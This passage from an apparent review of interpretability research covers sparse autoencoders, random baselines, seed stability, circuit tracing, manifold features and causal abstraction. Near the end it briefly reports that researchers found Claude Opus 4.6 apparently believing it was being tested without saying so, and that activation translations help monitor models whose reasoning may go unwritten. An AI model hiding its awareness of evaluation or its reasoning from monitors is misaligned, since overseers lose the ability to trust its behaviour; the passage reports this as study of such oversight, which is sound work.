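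Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their measure is better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the best one. They also argue that description length can't identify the best L0 for a given dictionary size, because the SAEs being compared must have nearly the same error, and changing L0 at a fixed size changes the error.

A higher L0 has drawbacks too. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that were active on a text stayed active when the text was paraphrased. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. As $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the share of rare latents that stayed active fell from 64.5 to 49.7 percent, although reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference, with averages ranging from 57.0 to 58.9 percent. With a larger $k$, the latents just above and below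 the cutoff have more similar scores, so a small change in wording can reorder them. The two studies used different networks and tests, so they don't contradict each other, but an L0 that suits one purpose may not suit another.

Choices of dictionary size vary just as widely. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studies networks that outline structures in medical images, compared dictionaries with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. It chose 16 because the latents were too broad at 8 and fragmented at 32, where many were never active. *ELROND* (2026), which studies image generators, kept $k$ at 32 and increased the dictionary from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. The number of latents in use rose only from 1,497 to 9,228, so it chose the smallest dictionary.

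### Dictionary size as the scale of a map

One defense of these choices is that dictionary size sets the level of detail, like the scale of a map. A road map of a country and a street plan of a town can both be correct, and which is better depends on the journey. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing a dictionary size for each task. When they tested how well single latents detected properties of a text, the best size depended on the property.

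The comparison works well for some kinds of splitting. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail could be useful. The comparison also works for novel latents, since a road map of a country leaves out most streets.

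Absorption doesn't fit the comparison with a more detailed map, which would add the towns in a county without moving them outside its border. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes for a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on those names, because each had its own latent. Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided such gaps in large dictionaries, which suggests that detail doesn't require them.

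Resolution also doesn't explain the mixtures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, because a latent that combines French poetry with a negative amount of "Harry Potter" isn't a coarser view of either concept.

The number of active latents (L0) means little without the size of the dictionary. In the example with five attributes, 5 active latents out of 50 give the same information about an object as 1 out of 100,000. L0 can therefore be used to rank two SAEs by simplicity only if their dictionaries are the same size and their errors are about equal. Even then, one dictionary may have many more hidden exceptions than the other.

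## Sparse dictionaries built on random directions

Random words can serve as concepts in a concept bottleneck model if there are enough of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has a very large number of latents, so its scores should be compared with a random baseline too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which one half stays random or nearly random. These SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on several tests that researchers use to show that latents are meaningful.

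### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. Some features occurred far more often than others, as is probably true of real text. The researchers set up four types of SAE to suit the data and counted how many features each recovered. A feature counted as recovered if one of the SAE's latents pointed in nearly the same direction as the feature.

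Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features (fewer than 300), although they explained about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents, recovered 43 percent. Common features probably account for most of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing most of the rare features.

The features in this test occurred independently of each other, which is unrealistic. On a benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 100 active latents, the other three types explained 84 to 89 percent of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was at most 0.50.

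### Freezing half of an SAE

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on real networks by comparing ordinary ones with three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary's directions are random and fixed, and training changes only the encoder. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine when each latent is active stay random, and training changes only the directions. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, training changes both the encoder and the directions, but every direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

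The researchers trained these SAEs on activations from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and ran three tests:

- For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent after reading texts that activate it. A second copy then uses the description to guess which of 100 new texts activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing at random scores 0.5.
- For sparse probing, a classifier has to detect a property of a text, such as positive sentiment, from the one latent that best separates texts with and without it.
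- For causal editing, the researchers replace some latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing one fact and at preserving the others.

The best restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Their scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, no single restricted SAE did this well on all three measures. The one that scored 0.69 for probing had a frozen decoder and scored only 0.55 for editing, while the one that scored 0.73 for editing had a soft-frozen decoder and scored 0.66 for probing. The frozen decoder's directions also weren't entirely arbitrary, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations.

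Across both models, ordinary SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. They explained significantly more variance in all 30. Each SAE had only three training runs, so a difference that wasn't significant could still be real.

### How much a nearly random direction can learn

The encoder of each restricted SAE still learns when each latent should be active, and the interpretability test depends only on that. A latent can therefore learn to respond to mentions of deadlines even if its direction in the dictionary is random, so these results don't show that an ordinary SAE's latents are no more meaningful than random ones. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. The test therefore distinguishes learned responses from random ones, although 30 percent is a lot for latents that learned nothing about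 when to respond.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has $0.8^2 = 64$ percent of its squared length along that starting point. Training can choose the other 36 percent freely. If all of it points toward some feature $f$ that is perpendicular to the random start $r$, the direction is

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

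and its cosine similarity to the feature is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Latents can also combine to match a feature more closely than each does alone. If four latents each contain $0.6f$ and their random parts are perpendicular to each other, their sum has a similarity of $2.4/\sqrt{2.4^2 + 4 \times 0.8^2} \approx 0.83$ to the feature, because the learned parts all point in the same direction and so add up faster than the random parts.

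Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that a soft-frozen dictionary of 73,728 latents can point exactly at a given feature. This rules out exact matches but not partial ones, and their experiment with stricter limits suggests that partial matches matter. The table is for one layer of Gemma, and the second column follows from the first.

| Minimum similarity to random start | Largest share that training can choose | Explained variance | Causal editing |
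|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.852 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.430 | 0.562 |

The largest drops in both columns come from removing the last 10 percent, so a small learned component seems to account for much of the performance. Korznikov and colleagues instead emphasize how little the editing score falls as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95.

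### What the baselines show about the tests

The baselines are stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs. Sparse probing picks the best latent from tens of thousands, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents will match any given concept by chance. Naming one latent out of 73,728 takes about 16 bits, which the test doesn't count. Even with a frozen encoder, the chosen latent scored 0.64, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

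Causal editing scores have a different weakness, because an edit that does nothing preserves every other fact and so should earn about half the marks. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen decoder failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.50 for probing. It still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. A small gap on that model is therefore weak evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

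The abstract of the November 2026 version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract listed by ICML, a machine learning conference, concludes only that the metrics can't establish that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The experiments on real activations support the narrower conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing it with them on each test separately.

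### SAEs trained on random networks

The opposite experiment fully trains the SAE but randomizes the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and in another they used the weights from before training. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and tested the descriptions.

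The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially with the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual vector in a trained network with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores then fell to near chance.

One likely explanation is that text has a sparse structure of its own, which a random network passes on. Suppose an input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the few features present in the text and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ produces

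$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the list $z$ is the same, so an SAE can still find a latent for the word "file" if "file" had its own direction in the input. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random networks with such steps preserved the sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

The number of different tokens that activate a latent did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, latents at every layer mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim that average interpretability scores don't show this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

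SAE researchers largely accepted the result but blamed the scoring. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter explained that latents for single tokens are the easiest to describe, since "activates on this token" is a complete description. Another quoted Leo Gao, who had trained SAEs on GPT-4, as saying he would "strongly bet" that latents from random networks are much worse.

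Commenters also noted that the control wasn't new. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Many of the SAE's latents responded to single tokens, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

### Different seeds, different latents

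If an SAE uncovered a network's own list of features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the latent it was paired with.

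Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of them, and two with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. SAEs shared a larger fraction of their latents when they had smaller dictionaries, trained for longer or used the original sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

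Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a partly reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. They used smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose and compared only the latents' directions, so the two results are compatible.

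Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. Substrings were mentioned in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

The unstable latents from different runs did cover much the same region of activation space. Different directions can cover the same region, just as any position on a map can be described using either north and east or northeast and northwest. But this region is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768, so finding it in different runs narrows down the individual features only a little.

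### Reproducibility and the amount of data

An SAE can also perform well before its latents have settled. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps the same and used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The table gives the percentage of latents shared with the 500-million-token run on Gemma 2 2B.

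| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the largest run, and sparse probing scores changed little with more data. Interpretability scores sometimes fell as the data increased. A researcher who checked only these scores could stop training a BatchTopK dictionary at 5 million tokens, when 98 percent of its latents would not match those of a longer run.

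The true agreement may be lower still. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching latents have the same index in both dictionaries, such as 1507. This would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, some of the similarity may come from the shared starting point rather than the data.

### Structure in the text and structure in the model

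Even a latent that reappears in every run may describe the text rather than the model. Every SAE trained on a random network could learn the same latent for "file", because the word appears in the text each time. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that study activations in isolation are likely to find features like this, which help describe the activations but play no part in the model's computations.

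A commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives the example of activations that lie along a complicated curve in a plane. If the next layer only rotates the plane, it treats every point the same way. A dictionary would still divide the curve into separate features, because that gives a sparse description of the data.

Another commenter suggests changing a feature's value and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. This is a fairly independent test for an SAE, because its usual training objective doesn't depend on what the model does with the activations afterwards. But someone replies that a direction similar to a true feature would also have an effect. Results from the soft-frozen decoder support this objection. It worked as well as an ordinary SAE for editing facts, even though each of its directions had to stay close to a random one. A successful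 edit is therefore good evidence that the model uses something in that direction, but weaker evidence that the latent is the unit the model uses.

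## Circuit diagrams drawn in dictionary features

Editing one latent can show that a direction affects the output, but not how a network gets from a question to an answer. To show that, researchers draw circuits, which are diagrams whose nodes are features and whose arrows show how strongly one feature influences another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced a way to draw one for a single answer. Their diagrams fit on a page, but every step in making one hides part of the computation.

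### A transcoder in place of the neurons

A language model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token separately. The MLP is nonlinear, so it is hard to say how much a feature before it contributes to a feature after it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) only rewrites the activation at one point, so it doesn't solve this problem. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary.

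Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature values $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

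where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training balances reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty.

The largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. An average of 88 were active per token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 percent.

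Replacing the output of every MLP with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token in 50 percent of tests. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The replacement model also keeps the original attention heads, so the matches don't come from the features alone.

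A model that agrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between the true and predicted MLP outputs at every layer and token. They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale its residual stream. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match however bad the transcoder is, even if no feature is active, so the match is not evidence for the features.

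### How a model completes an acronym

One published example uses the 18-layer model and the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The full diagram has a node for each prompt token, each active feature at each token, each likely output and each correction, which appears as an error node.

With the attention patterns fixed and the MLPs replaced, the direct effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is a simple product,

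$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's value and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between the two. The arrows into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. For example, arrows of 3, 2 and −1 would give an input of 4.

The main paths in this example start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right position, and these promote features for saying "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that already begins with N.

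This account emerges only after heavy pruning. With 88 active features per token, a prompt of eight tokens would start with about 700 feature nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of arrows. To decide what to keep, they take the absolute value of every arrow and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of scaled arrows, the total influence between nodes along paths of any length is

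$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

A path's strength is the product of the weights on its arrows. If half of an output's input comes from feature P, and 40 percent of P's input comes from feature Q, then Q has an influence of 0.2 on the output through P. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the arrows responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. The defaults typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and arrows by a factor of 500.

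The table shows how different thresholds affect the diagram for another acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the diagram, excluding error nodes.

| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

If the usual factor of 10 applied here, the unpruned diagram had about 550 nodes. An explanation of the same answer can have 27 parts or 236, depending on a threshold that researchers choose.

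The last step is to group nodes by hand into "supernodes". The three features active on "Digital" respond to different capitalizations and contexts of the word. Only the fact that the word starts with D matters for this prompt, so the published diagram shows all three as one box.

To test the diagram, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of all the features in a supernode and ran the original model. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for saying "DA". These results support the diagram's broad outline, but they are weaker evidence for the strength of each arrow. This is because Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed and chose the range of layers where each suppression had the largest effect on the output.

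Most prompts do not yield such a clear account. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, about 25 percent of prompts gave a satisfying insight.

### Fixed attention, error nodes and supernodes

The word "National" has almost no influence in the diagram for "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In other cases, the diagram misses the whole explanation because the method doesn't explain these patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The diagram shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model copied from there because the word before it was also "Aunt". When the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the diagram traces the answer back to option B but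 doesn't show how the model identified it as correct.

Error nodes represent the part of the model's computation that the features leave unexplained. They have arrows going out but none coming in, so any path traced back to one ends there. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

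Small errors also accumulate along a path. If features supply 80 percent of the input at each step, only 64 percent of the influence can be traced back through two steps and 51 percent through three. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61, so 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the other 39 percent came from error nodes.

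Shorter paths reduce this loss, and they are one reason Ameisen and colleagues chose features that write to many layers. In another example, the average path length was 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a chain of seven Copenhagen features became a single step. But a cross-layer feature needs its own output direction for every layer it writes to, which in an 18-layer model means about nine times as many output weights per feature. Some of the complexity has therefore moved from the diagram into the dictionary. The shorter Copenhagen diagram also leaves out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model has this loop, the simpler diagram is wrong about how the model works.

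Supernodes can make a group of features look like one general concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labeled "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features for different prompts, because larger dictionaries cause feature splitting. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize a math problem.

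The diagrams also show only active features, although a model may give an answer because some feature is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but must first guess which of millions of inactive features to look at.

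The corrected replacement model matches the original only until a feature is changed. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both models, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew in later layers. The directions matched slightly less well with larger dictionaries, even though these reconstruct the original outputs better. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

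### Structure in the reconstruction error

Researchers call the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct "dark matter". Leaving it out of an explanation may do harm, because it isn't just random noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues used a linear function of the original activation to predict a sparse autoencoder's error. They recovered about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of the variation in its length.

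A missing feature would produce this pattern. Suppose an activation is a sum of three perpendicular directions of length 1, and the dictionary contains only the first two. The error is then the activation's component along the third direction $f$,

$$e = f f^\top a,$$

which is a fixed matrix times the activation. Linear prediction therefore recovers it completely. Engels and colleagues found that the predictable part of the error did seem to contain more features that the SAE had not yet learned. SAEs trained on the unpredictable part did worse. The unpredictable part still mattered to the model, since it accounted for a proportional share of the damage when the researchers substituted the SAE's reconstruction for the activation.

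Larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same pieces of text as smaller ones. The formula fitted to SAEs on GPT-4 also suggests that size alone won't remove the error, because its second term doesn't depend on the number of latents. With 32 active latents, that term leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained at any dictionary size. The 20 percent figure is an extrapolation far beyond the SAEs the researchers trained, and allowing more active latents would lower it.

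A modest reconstruction error can also make a model's predictions much worse. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that it is hard to convert a loss in prediction quality into computing power accurately. A circuit needs dictionaries at many layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

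### A curve divided into features

Features can also make a model look more complicated than it is. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although it receives text as tokens of varying length. It also has to infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

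In the transcoder's dictionary, the character count appears as about ten features, each active over a different range of counts, with overlaps between neighbors. But averaging the activations for each count produced a smooth curve in a space of about six dimensions. The features divide this curve into sections, and a single number, the position along the curve, carries the same information.

The curve's shape makes the next step easy. In a simplified version with two dimensions, the model could represent a count $c$ as a point on a circle,

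$$u(c) = (\cos \omega c,\ \sin \omega c).$$

Rotating this point by an angle $\omega d$ gives $u(c + d)$. If the line width $w$ is a point on the same circle, the product of the two vectors is

$$u(c + d) \cdot u(w) = \cos\big(\omega\,(c + d - w)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $d$ characters remain. Attention heads compare tokens through products of this kind, so a head can detect that the line is nearly full by rotating one set of points before comparing it with the other. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this, with different offsets, and their combined output gives a fairly precise estimate of the space left.

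The simplified version also suggests why the real curve bends through more than two dimensions. At 1 degree per character, a difference of ten characters lowers the product only from 1 to 0.985. At 6 degrees per character, the same difference lowers it to 0.5, but the points repeat every 60 characters. With more dimensions, a curve can combine slow and fast turns to separate nearby counts without confusing distant ones.

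The model then represents the space left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

The researchers tested the account by intervening on the activations. Removing the subspace that contains the curve mainly made the model worse at predicting line breaks, and replacing the curve position for one count with the position for another changed where the model expected the line to end. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, much as an optical illusion disrupts a person's judgment of length. One is "@@", which appears in listings of changes to code. When the researchers inserted it in ordinary text, heads that normally help to count from the start of the line attended to it.

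The geometric description needs six directions for the count instead of about ten, which is a small saving. It saves much more in describing the comparison. Ten features for the count and ten for the width would form 100 pairs, each with its own interaction, while the geometric description needs one rotation per head. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" on the interpretation. A circuit diagram with fixed attention patterns would omit the comparison, because the model makes it while computing those patterns.

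However, the researchers could average activations by character count only because they knew to look for that quantity, which the features had helped them find. A dictionary can uncover pieces of a curve without anyone first guessing what the curve measures, so it can be a good starting point even when it is a poor final description.

Arithmetic also shows a mixture of real and apparent complexity. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features prominent on two-digit addition problems. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark had given a geometric description of how language models add, using a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the most compact way to divide the computation, and that some of the weaker, roughly periodic ones may be artifacts. But others, such as features for sums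 beginning with particular digits, don't fit the periodic description.

Some of the intermediate features are also necessary. A feature adds up its inputs before it applies a threshold, so if $p(x, y)$ is the total for the numbers $x$ and $y$,

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above zero, at least one of the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must be too. A feature with a threshold at zero that is active for the first two sums would therefore also be active for at least one of the others, so it could not detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model's own neurons have the same limitation. Features for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" are therefore likely to reflect real steps in the model, and a shorter description without them would leave out part of how it adds.

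### Neurons, text and the aim of a complete account

Some researchers now question whether circuits need a learned dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that most neurons in current models are understandable. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. A diagram that included every neuron would need no error nodes, but it would be enormous. Dropping the weakly active neurons to shrink it would create a remainder again. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons, with weak activations removed, did substantially worse than transcoders.

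More recent results support using neurons for some practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons based on what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Detecting a type of text is a much easier test than explaining how a model reached an answer.

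Another approach replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description can be a short paragraph that anyone can read, but translating to and from it takes two entire language models. Training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers used other methods to check their main findings, which included cases where Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe that it was being tested but did not say so.

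The two best-known interpretability teams in industry have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions it could test directly. Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) says the team had previously aimed to understand a network fully by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact.

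Difficulty was only one reason for the change. Lindsey also cites the need to investigate real incidents of misbehavior and the risk that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But according to the update, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses these translations to help monitor its models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

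## Limits on the translation from network to explanation

A circuit diagram and a written description of an activation both depend on a translation from a network's numbers into terms people understand. If there is no limit on how complicated that translation can be, it can supply the whole explanation by itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for causal abstraction, a popular way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

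### Swapping parts of two runs

Suppose a network receives four objects, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and has to compute

$$(a == b) == (c == d),$$

where == means "is equal to". The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the two results. Another copies $a$ and does everything else in a single last step. Both always give the same answers, so the network's answers can't show which algorithm it uses.

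Causal abstraction tests the intermediate steps. In one input, $a$ equals $b$ but $c$ and $d$ differ, so the pair-by-pair algorithm compares "true" with "false" and outputs "false". In a second input, $a$ and $b$ differ. Copying only the left pair's result from the second run into the first makes the algorithm compare "false" with "false" and output "true". If the network also stores a result for the left pair, copying that part of its activation from the second run into the first should change the network's output in the same way. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every such swap has the same effect on both.

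A network may spread one result over many neurons, so researchers first need an alignment map. This is a reversible function $\phi$ that rewrites an activation as a list of new variables, some of which the researchers assign to each step of the algorithm. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations from the two runs and $S$ is the set of variables for the left pair, the swapped activation is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_2)_S,\ \phi(h_1)_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

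The network then continues from $h'$. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of test swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed this measure and showed how to find $\phi$ by training it on example swaps. They allowed only linear maps, which amount to rotating the activation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

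### A map that fits any algorithm

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- For every possible answer and every layer, some activation at that layer makes the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
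- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the same task, there is an alignment map with which every swap succeeds.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. It first assigns a code to each activation that an input can produce, so that every variable in the code identifies the input. For example, input 1 could become (1, 1) and input 2 could become (2, 2). Either variable is enough to work out the whole input, and so whether $a$ equals $b$, or anything else the algorithm computes. There are always enough codes, because there are more real numbers than inputs.

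Suppose the first variable stands for the left pair, and someone copies its value from input 2 into input 1. The result is (2, 1), a code that no input produces, so the proof can define which activation $\phi^{-1}$ returns for it. If the algorithm's answer after this swap is "true", $\phi^{-1}$ returns an activation that makes the network answer "true". At least one such activation exists by assumption, and slightly changing it doesn't change the answer, so there are infinitely many. The proof does the same for every other possible swap, using a different activation each time.

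The resulting map is a table of the algorithm's outputs. Just as the definition of Lewis's predicate $F$ contained an entire theory, $\phi$ contains the entire algorithm. The network only has to produce each output when it receives a suitable activation.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual kind of language model, almost surely satisfy the second when their weights are random and the numbers are exact. The third can fail in models with very large vocabularies, although this seems rare in practice. But the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Training might not find it, and a map that works on the training swaps might fail on new ones.

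### Random networks that pass the test

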